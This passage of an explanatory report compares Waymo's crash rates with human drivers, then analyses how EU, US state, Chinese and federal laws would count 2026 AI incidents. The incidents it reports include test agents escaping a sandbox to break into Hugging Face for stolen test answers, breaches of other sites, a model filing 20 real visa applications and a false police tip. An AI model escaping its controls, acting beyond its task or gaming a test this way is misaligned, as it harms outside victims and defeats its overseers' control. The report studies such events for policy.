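A rule change can also distort the rate. If a new damage threshold had removed ten of the 40 crashes in year 2, the rate would have fallen by half, to 1.0, but part of that drop would have come from the new threshold alone.

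Abraham and colleagues found that monthly counts of autonomous-vehicle incidents rose slightly while incidents per million miles fell, though either trend could easily be due to chance. The average rate was 1.67 incidents per million miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. They caution against reading much into this comparison, because the incidents came from several places and included near misses, while the mileage covered only California.

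The figure for human drivers also uses a different unit. It counts crashes, while a fleet operator effectively counts its own vehicles that crash. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. In 2022, police nationwide recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure makes the robotaxis look worse than they are.

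### How Waymo matches robotaxis with human drivers

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, voluntarily publishes its mileage and its own comparison with human drivers. Its crash data come from its reports to NHTSA, and the human data come from police records. Waymo counts crashed vehicles in both, but has to make three other adjustments.

Waymo must report many bumps that human drivers would not report to the police. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those it reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. The comparison therefore focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its vehicle was not touched or was properly parked, because police data exclude such vehicles.

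An NHTSA study estimated that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore divides the police-reported injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by about 47%. It does not adjust the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the same counties and leaves out freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the areas where its vehicles drive most. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. They do 20% of their driving downtown, so their average is 2.8. If robotaxis do 70% of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8 (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2). A robotaxi rate of 3.5 would be 25% above the city average but 27% below the fair benchmark.

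Crash rates also differ widely between places in the real data. The benchmark rate of injury crashes for human drivers is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

### What the newest comparison found

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

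| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Approximate range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | 79–85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | 77–85% |

The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the approximate number of Waymo crashes, treating the human benchmark as exact. The range is widest for serious crashes because Waymo had only about three, compared with 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. An earlier Waymo analysis covering about 170 million miles found reductions of 92%, 82% and 83% respectively, so the results have changed little as the mileage has grown.

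Without the correction for unreported crashes, the injury rate for human drivers would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, but Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The improvement varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the human benchmark, and 88 in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, compared with 169 expected. Rear-end collisions therefore make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo's robotaxis have about half as many rear-end collisions per mile as human drivers, but someone who saw only the shares might conclude that they are unusually prone to them.

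Researchers can learn less about companies that do not publish mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports automated driving crashes to NHTSA. The comparison can show which types are unusually common for a company, but not whether its vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers.

### How far to trust the comparison

The most obvious objection is that Waymo is assessing itself. The company points out that its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Repeating it would catch arithmetic mistakes, but outsiders still have to accept Waymo's count of its miles. Insurance claims provide a partly separate check, although Waymo collaborated on that research too. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design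 Domain Shift* (2026), a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

The average human driver may also be too low a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The Swiss Re study partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with recent car models, which reduced the differences only to 86% and 90%. No comparable mileage data exist for sober, attentive drivers. Waymo replies that it compares its cars with driving as it is now. That is the right benchmark for estimating how many injuries robotaxis prevent, but a weak one for deciding how safe they should be.

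Empty robotaxis have nobody inside to injure, which could also lower the injury figures, but they are unlikely to explain most of the difference. Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash. Its airbags go off whether or not the car is empty, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

Quartz (2026) also reports the criticism that Waymo's vehicles travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. This does not make the comparison unfair, because the benchmark comes from the same cities and excludes freeways, but the results should not be applied to freeways or snowy roads. The benchmark is also an incomplete match for Waymo's driving, because the human mileage data do not include the time of day, and crashes are more common late at night.

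The 95% reduction in serious injuries is less certain than it appears. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report. It has counted only three serious crashes, so three more would lower the reduction to 90%. Waymo does not publish a result for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference reliably. At the national rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect only three or four deaths over that distance.

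The 2025 amendment may also have created a small gap in the injury figures. Waymo states that it must report every crash with an alleged injury, but the current rules no longer require this. If a car runs into a robotaxi and does less than $1,000 of damage, and the car's driver has a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital, the operator need not report the crash. Such cases are probably rare, because repairing a car covered in sensors is expensive. But if Waymo stopped reporting them, its injury rate would fall slightly in June 2025 without any change in its driving, while the human benchmark would stay the same.

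## One AI breach under several laws: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

American robotaxi operators report crashes to one agency under one definition. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, face separate reporting laws in the EU, China and several American states. An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested several of these laws at once. OpenAI told the EU about it, but officials in California said it fell below the threshold in their state's law.

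### What happened

On 16 July Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing how well agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous uses and confined the agents to an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

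OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the breach mainly to the unreleased model and describes the incident as the most severe of its kind that the company has found. Nobody was physically injured and the financial damage was limited, but a company that had no part in the test bore the cost. The breach therefore fits the OECD's broad definition of an AI incident, which includes financial loss, but the reporting laws use narrower categories.

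### The four harms in EU law

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four harms. The act leaves many of the terms undefined or vague (DLA Piper, 2025), so two of the four harms are hard to rule out.

| Harm in Article 3(49) | Did the breach cause it? |
|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | No |
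| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not, since the disruption would have to be irreversible |
| Infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights | Possibly, if the agents reached the personal data of people in the EU |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Possibly, if an intrusion into computer systems is harm to property, and this one was serious enough |

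Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets specific deadlines for these reports. The law firm act legal lists them on its page *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
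|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3(49) does not include them in the four harms it lists. The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that treat such breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the guidelines are not binding.

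### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Lawyers disagree about whether the act required a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that it did, but that the act may not cover future incidents. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the breach because none of the four harms occurred. They cite Herbosch's article in support, though it reaches the opposite conclusion about this case.

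The status of the main model is also disputed. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. OpenAI had used the unreleased model only internally, so Article 55 might not have applied to it. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the act as "product legislation" built around the moment when a product reaches the market.

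The Commission told Soares that its rules on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. This argument works best for a model that eventually goes on sale, because its training is then the first stage of a product's life. It is harder to apply to a research model that the company never releases. The exemption is also a weaker defence of OpenAI's position for GPT-5.6 Sol, since Arnold and Llerena describe only the other model as unreleased.

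The case against a duty to report seems slightly stronger on the wording of the act alone, because only a generous reading would find one of the four harms. But OpenAI had signed the Code, and a signatory that ignored the five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks would struggle to use the Code as proof that it was following the law.

While the definition is uncertain, the official count depends partly on each company's choices. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. It also filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a disused German wiki, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, could not match that event to any of the four harms. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report about a separate incident in which its models reached RubyGems, a public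 software library. A register built from formal reports would therefore include the wiki but not RubyGems, a difference that does not seem to reflect how serious the two events were.

### The AI Office's inquiry

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, about two weeks after the breach became public. By September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then revealed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient.

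In late November, the Commission was still gathering information for its inquiry. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety and security practices. It had also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

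It is not obvious how many incidents there were. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Those escapes and the July breach could be counted as one incident or several. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations, which could be counted as one incident or three. The Code lets a company group similar incidents in one report, as long as it meets the deadline for the earliest. Two companies with identical records could therefore submit different numbers of reports without breaking any rule.

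### The wait for Article 73

Article 73 places a separate duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. They must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, to the authority in the member state where the incident happened. Neither an internal cyberattack test nor the models in it would normally count as a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not have covered the Hugging Face breach.

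Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring to 2 December 2027. Uuk gives the same date for another duty, which requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's rights before they use it. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the act, and the postponement does not clearly cover it. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so on the most natural reading, the provider of a hiring system has nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027.

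The Commission also appears not to have issued final guidance. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The first European figures on discriminatory hiring software are therefore unlikely before 2028.

### California's threshold, copied in New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident".

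| Kind of critical safety incident | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or takes them, and this causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No, because the damage was far too small |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
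| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, under certain conditions | Unclear |

California's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. The breach at Hugging Face was therefore the kind of conduct California's legislators had in mind. Only its scale kept it outside the definition, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

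The fourth kind does not require any harm, but it has several conditions that must all be true at once. Arnold and Llerena go through them:

- **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and it is not publicly known whether they tried to hide what they were doing.
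- **It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.** OpenAI's test was meant to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment. As far as is known, it was not meant to bring out deception or an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
- **The incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to satisfy, because a breach with limited costs is a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

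Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials decided the breach did not meet the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in identical terms. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face announced the breach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common template. This makes counts easier to compare than under the older American criminal codes, which each state wrote separately, but it also means that all three states will leave out the same events.

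### Deadlines, recipients and what becomes public

Laws that define an incident the same way can still produce different totals, because they differ in when a report is due, who receives it and what the authorities publish.

| Law | In force | First report due | Who receives it | Regular public figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Since August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | None required |
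| EU, Article 73 | In practice, probably December 2027 | 2 to 15 days | Authority in the member state | None required |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary, from 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by that office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Anonymised yearly summary, first due by January 2029 |

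California and Illinois also require a company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The date for Illinois's first summary comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the bill that a senator filed in May 2026.

The reporting periods also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. Under the Illinois bill, the 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If both periods started on 20 December, the report to Illinois would be due on 23 December and the report to California on 4 January. The same incident could then appear in different years in the two states' figures.

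A developer with a critical safety incident may have to report it to all three states. Each state would correctly count one incident, but anyone who added up their totals would count three. Because the summaries in California and Illinois are anonymous, outsiders could not easily find the duplicates.

California's yearly figure will cover only the incidents that its Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since the last summary. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. If it hires more staff and reads more of the public's reports, the total could rise without any change in the number of incidents. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that the summary will not identify the models involved.

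The first summary is due on 1 January 2027. It will not include the Hugging Face incident, the best-known AI accident of 2026, unless the state changes its position on the threshold.

### China's rules start from content

In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Under China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in 2023, the trigger is instead illegal content. A provider that finds such content in its service must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover an internal test in the United States.

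China also has general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, which require the operator of the affected network to report them. If a rogue agent broke into a Chinese company, the company would report the breach, and the record might not mention AI. A Chinese total of reports about generative AI would therefore consist largely of forbidden content, some of which is legal elsewhere, and could not sensibly be compared with a European total of deaths and infringements of rights.

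### The American federal process

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the older laws that might apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. A company that notices alarming behaviour during a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if there was no data breach and no effect on investors or consumers.

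The federal government began to build a reporting process in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one case, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

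A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. In mid-October it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents.

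The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator set. The definition applies whether or not the incident affects anyone outside the company. An event is not a control incident if an outsider caused the behaviour, for instance by hiding malicious instructions in a web page.

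The Hugging Face breach fits this definition much more easily than those in the state laws, because the agents left a closed environment without being told to. It was also a cybersecurity incident, since Hugging Face's systems were the target. OpenAI could report the breach as a control incident, and Hugging Face could report it as a cyberattack. A federal register would need to link the two reports to avoid counting the breach twice.

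For the OECD, a near miss is an event that almost caused harm, but in the federal guidance it is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and a control incident may be harmless. The visa applications are therefore an incident under the federal guidance but at most a hazard under the OECD's definition. Incident counts from the two systems would measure different things.

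### Five events under four sets of rules

The table below covers the visa applications, the Hugging Face breach and a third case, in which an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering that breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. The last two rows describe types of event rather than particular cases.

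| Event | EU, general-purpose models (Article 55) | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73, once it applies) | California, New York and Illinois | US federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face breach** | **Unclear:** none of the four harms plainly occurred, and the main model was unreleased | **Not counted:** not a high-risk system | **Not counted:** nobody was hurt, and California found its threshold unmet | **Counted:** the agents escaped their operator's controls uninstructed |
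| **Medicare statistics portal** | **Unclear:** a cyberattack, but with no known harm of the four kinds | **Not counted:** not a high-risk system | **Not counted:** no known injury, and no known deception of OpenAI | **Unclear:** depends on the agent's instructions, and on whether it was in training or testing |
| **Visa applications** | **Not counted:** none of the four harms occurred | **Not counted:** not a high-risk system | **Not counted:** no injury, and no known deception of Anthropic | **Counted:** the model left its practice task for a live website |
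| **Suicide after chatbot use** | **Counted:** a death, if there is reasonable suspicion that a covered model contributed | **Not counted:** a general chatbot is not normally high-risk | **Unclear:** a death, but a harmful reply may not be a "loss of control" | **Not counted:** no agent broke through its operator's controls |
| **Discriminatory hiring system** | **Unclear:** depends on which model the system uses | **Counted:** hiring is a high-risk use, and discrimination infringes fundamental rights | **Not counted:** no injury or catastrophic damage | **Not counted:** no agent broke through its operator's controls |

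If all five events happened in one year, with Article 73 in force, the EU would count two to four. The three states would count none, or one if a harmful reply qualified as a loss of control. A register based on the federal guidance would contain two or three. The EU and federal totals could both be two with no event in common, because the EU's two certain cases are the suicide and the hiring system, while the federal register's are the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications.

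Each row in the table also counts as one event. A register that counted every visa application separately would add 20 for Anthropic. If a hiring system wrongly rejected 400 women, the EU total might grow by one or by 400, and Article 3(49) does not determine which.

China's rules on generative AI would leave out the first three events, since none involved a service offered to the public there. They might cover a chatbot that encouraged suicide in China, because the reply itself could be illegal content. They would probably not cover a hiring tool that an employer used only internally.

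How a law treats causation matters more for the suicide than for the other events. Under the Code, a company is expected to report a death once it reasonably suspects that its model contributed, whereas California's law requires a loss of control "causing" death or injury and does not define loss of control. Few families or coroners could prove that a chatbot caused a suicide, but long conversations about methods might well be enough for reasonable suspicion. Even if the definitions were otherwise the same, the EU would probably count more of these deaths than California.

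### Should near misses and internal tests count?

Several proposals would widen the American laws to cover what happened at Hugging Face. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the think tank GovAI in September 2026, recommends mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers often run their most capable models internally first, with fewer safeguards than the public versions. If a law required reports only after a product launch or after deaths, governments would learn of a danger too late to prevent it.

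They also object to making companies establish deception or increased risk before they have to report an incident. Investigators often need the details in the report to decide whether there was deception. Under SB 53, a developer can reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report if it is unsure whether its model deceived it, and nobody outside the company then has the information to dispute that.

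EU rules already give near misses a limited role. The AI Act does not mention them, but under the Code a company may have to reassess its risks after one. According to act legal, a company's full account of a serious incident must also include any related patterns it has detected, such as data on near misses. A company need not report a near miss separately to the AI Office if it leads to nothing worse.

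OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, has also asked California for wider rules, including a requirement to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one expert says such rules could protect OpenAI's lead because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the monitoring. That is a good reason to keep reports short and cheap, but the information may still be useful. NHTSA gave a similar reason for declining to collect near misses.

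The legal risk to companies may be a greater obstacle. A candid report might state what failed, when engineers noticed and which safeguards were too weak. Hoefer points out that these details would help people prevent the next incident, but would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and GovAI suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early. Without such protection, a duty to report near misses might lead careful companies to file many vague reports and careless companies to file none.

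A badly designed reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a report is due only when a risk assessment finds something, a company can avoid reporting by assessing less. They suggest minimum standards for the assessments. They would also keep urgent deadlines for the most severe incidents and allow more time for many others, including breaches like the one at Hugging Face.

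Near-miss totals are also hard to compare because they depend heavily on how much testing a company does. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests in one year, and an agent gets out of its test environment in 2% of them. The next year, the company runs 5,000 tests with a safer model, which gets out in 1%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share in which the agent escapes | 2% | 1% |
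| **Escapes** | **20** | **50** |

If a developer runs five times as many tests on a model that has become half as likely to escape in each one, the number of escapes rises by 150%. A competitor that ran no tests would report none. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by excluding deception that a test was designed to bring out, but the exclusion would not cover unexpected incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

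The case for reporting near misses is therefore much stronger than the case for adding them to a total. An engineer or regulator can learn from a single escape without knowing how many others there were. But a published count that combined escapes in testing with injuries to the public would make the companies that test most thoroughly look the most dangerous.

Internal testing differs from near misses because a test can do real harm. Hugging Face was not taking part in OpenAI's evaluation, and it would have suffered the same harm if the agents had belonged to a paying customer. A register that leaves out an event because the model was still in testing classifies the harm by what the developer was doing and ignores what happened to the victim.

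Harm during testing can also take longer to discover. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A register would count the incident in the third quarter if it used the date of the event, and in the fourth if it used the date of the report. The police complained about the delay of roughly two months, but most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a 72-hour deadline that starts with discovery would not have shortened that part.

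## Counting rules for AI incidents

In all seven cases, totals rose, fell or differed between places for reasons unrelated to the amount of harm. The cases differ in whether anyone could correct the figures afterwards. Rantala and Brå could recalculate crime figures under other rules because the police had kept detailed records. HMIC could measure how much crime went unrecorded because its auditors could read police files. Nobody can yet recalculate the figures for AI incidents in general or measure how many go unrecorded.

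Governments have only just begun to collect reports about AI, so most can still choose their rules before they have years of figures to convert. Perset and colleagues argue that aligning national systems later would be costly and inefficient. American police took thirty years to change systems, which suggests they are right.

### What counts as one event

A register first needs a rule for what counts as one event. Under one workable rule, a single event includes all the harm that one fault or deliberate act causes through one AI system until somebody corrects it. If an error in a chatbot's medical data leads it to give 300 patients the same wrong dose, that is one event with 300 victims. It counts as a new event if the developer fixes the error and it comes back a year later.

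Often nobody knows whether two harms have the same cause. Two teenagers may harm themselves after talking to the same chatbot, and engineers may never find out whether one fault produced both conversations. The register should then count two events and merge them only if an investigation finds a shared fault, because detailed records are easy to merge but a combined record may be impossible to split, as the American and Swedish conversions showed.

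If incidents with the same cause count as one event, the number of events can fall simply because investigators find a shared cause. This is a drawback of the rule. If they trace twelve car crashes to one steering fault, twelve events become one. The number of victims stays the same, so a register should always publish it beside the number of events. Road safety agencies can also keep counting crashes, because each crash has a clear time and place.

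### The rules and the evidence for them

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Describe each harm by what happened, and map each law's categories to that description | Sweden's rape figures would fall by three quarters under German law and counting rules |
| Keep every harm in the record, and publish the rule that turns records into a headline total | English police recorded 8% fewer domestic abuse crimes after a return to one crime per incident, though other rules changed too |
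| Publish the number of events and the number of victims | The American victim survey's largest total for violence in 2024 was 61% above its smallest |
| Record where the harm happened and where the provider is based | American technology companies report European data breaches in Ireland |
| Record the date of the event and the date of the report | The OECD monitor can list a death from 2024 again in 2025 |
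| Give each event one identifier that every register uses | California, New York and Illinois may each count the same incident |
| List near misses separately | A company that runs more tests sees more AI agents escape |
| Publish figures under both the old and the new definition when a definition changes | A new definition raised the FBI's rape estimate by nearly 40% |
| Audit the organisations that report | English police left 19% of reported crimes unrecorded in 2014 |
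| Collect exposure | Waymo's crashes are comparable with those of human drivers only because it publishes its mileage |

The first rule needs a list of plain descriptions, such as "an AI system wrongly refused someone a payment". Lawyers in each country then note which of their legal categories, if any, covers each description. In the EU, a wrongful refusal might infringe fundamental rights and so count as a serious incident. California's SB 53 has no category for it, but a shared register would still contain the Californian cases, and anyone could see that the state's legal total was zero because the law doesn't cover them.

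If every harm is kept, the totals for different harms will overlap. An event that causes both financial loss and distress belongs under both headings but adds only one to the total number of events. The register should include a note on this next to the figures, because readers will otherwise add up the headings and count some events twice.

The first authority to receive a report could issue the shared identifier and enter it in a common index with the name of the AI system, the date and the countries affected. Other authorities would search the index before opening a new record. Aviation already combines reports in a similar way. Reports of aircraft hitting birds and other animals reach the American aviation regulator through one main system and at least ten others. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that these systems together capture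 91% of such collisions involving commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7% that came from someone else.

Exposure data cannot come from incident reports, because a company with no incidents would never file one. Providers would have to regularly report how much their systems are used, in a unit that suits the product, such as miles, conversations or decisions.

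### A faulty benefits system in three countries

Suppose government agencies in countries A, B and C use the same company's system to decide claims for income support. In October an update makes the system treat some claimants' rent as income, so they seem too well off to qualify. A journalist uncovers the fault the following March. By then the system has wrongly refused 4,000 people, two of whom died of cold after they could no longer pay for heating.

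| Total | What adds one | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Each fault | How many separate failures do engineers have to prevent next time? |
| **3** | Each country where the fault did harm | How many national authorities have to respond? |
| **4,000** | Each person harmed | How many people are owed a new decision or other redress? |
| **2** | Each person who suffered the most serious harm | How many people died? |

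Each total is correct for a different question. If one country publishes the first kind of total and another publishes the third, a newspaper cannot validly compare them.

The total of 3 can also appear by accident, if each country correctly reports one event and somebody adds up the national figures. A rule like the FBI's old hierarchy would produce the total of 2, leaving out the other 3,998 people. Counting reports would give a total of 6 if the company and the local agency both reported the fault in each country.

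Under the proposed rules, the three countries would publish the following figures. The number of claims is the exposure.

| | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| People wrongly refused | 2,500 | 1,000 | 500 | **4,000** |
| Deaths | 0 | 2 | 0 | **2** |
| Claims the system decided | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | **620,000** |
| Wrongful refusals per 1,000 claims | 5 | 10 | 25 | **6.5** |

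The total is one event because all three countries use the same identifier. Country A has the most victims but the lowest rate, and a claimant in C was five times as likely to be harmed as a claimant in A. A minister in C who saw only the number of victims might think that the country was not badly affected.

If the company is based in country D, which doesn't use the system, a table sorted by the provider's home country would show one event in D and none in A, B or C. This table would be useful to D's regulator, which may be the only one able to inspect the company's code, but it would badly mislead anyone asking where people were harmed.

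The fault began in one calendar year and came to light in the next. Counting by event date puts the event in the first year and each refusal in the year it happened. Counting by report date puts everything in the second year, so the first appears free of harm. Statisticians need the event date to follow trends in harm, and both dates to estimate how many recent events are still missing from the record.

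The two deaths are harder to count than the refusals. The OECD's definition includes indirect harm, but a coroner might attribute a death to the cold, an old heart condition or the lost income. The countries would need a common test, such as whether the refusal probably contributed to the death. They should also mark a death as suspected until someone has investigated it. Otherwise B might record two deaths where a stricter country would record none.

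### How the existing templates compare

Perset and colleagues began the OECD's 2025 framework with 88 possible criteria, or items of information. These came from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's own monitor, its scheme for classifying AI systems and its portal on product recalls. They kept 29, of which seven are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
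- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date and the country are optional, although the country appeared in at least three of the four sources. Someone could therefore submit a complete report that nobody could assign to a year or a place. The number of people affected is optional too, and the framework has no rule for what counts as one incident. The benefits fault could be submitted as one report listing three countries or as three reports listing one each.

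In *AI Incidents* (2025), Dixon and Frase propose a list of components for compulsory reports. Their paper was published by CSET, the research centre that developed one of the taxonomies in the AI Incident Database. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, by Sidhu and colleagues, includes a draft reporting form. The table compares the list and the form with the OECD framework.

| | OECD | CSET | *Open Problems* |
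|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for what counts as one incident | No | No | No |
| Several types of harm per incident | Mandatory | Yes | Mandatory |
| Number of people harmed | Optional | Yes | Optional |
| Country where the harm happened | Optional | Yes | No |
| Provider's home country | No | Not specified | No |
| Date the incident began | Optional | Yes | Mandatory, but can be "unknown" |
| Date of the report | No | No | Automatic |
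| Identifier | No | No | Yes, from the body that receives the report |
| Near misses separate from hazards | No | Yes | No |
| Amount of use | Only a broad category, optional | No | No |

CSET's list comes closest on place and near misses. Dixon and Frase separate a near miss, such as a driverless car that runs a stop sign when nobody else is at the junction, from a hazard, which is an unsafe condition that has not yet led to an event. Despite its name, their term "exposed population size" means the number of people harmed, so it can't serve as the exposure in a rate.

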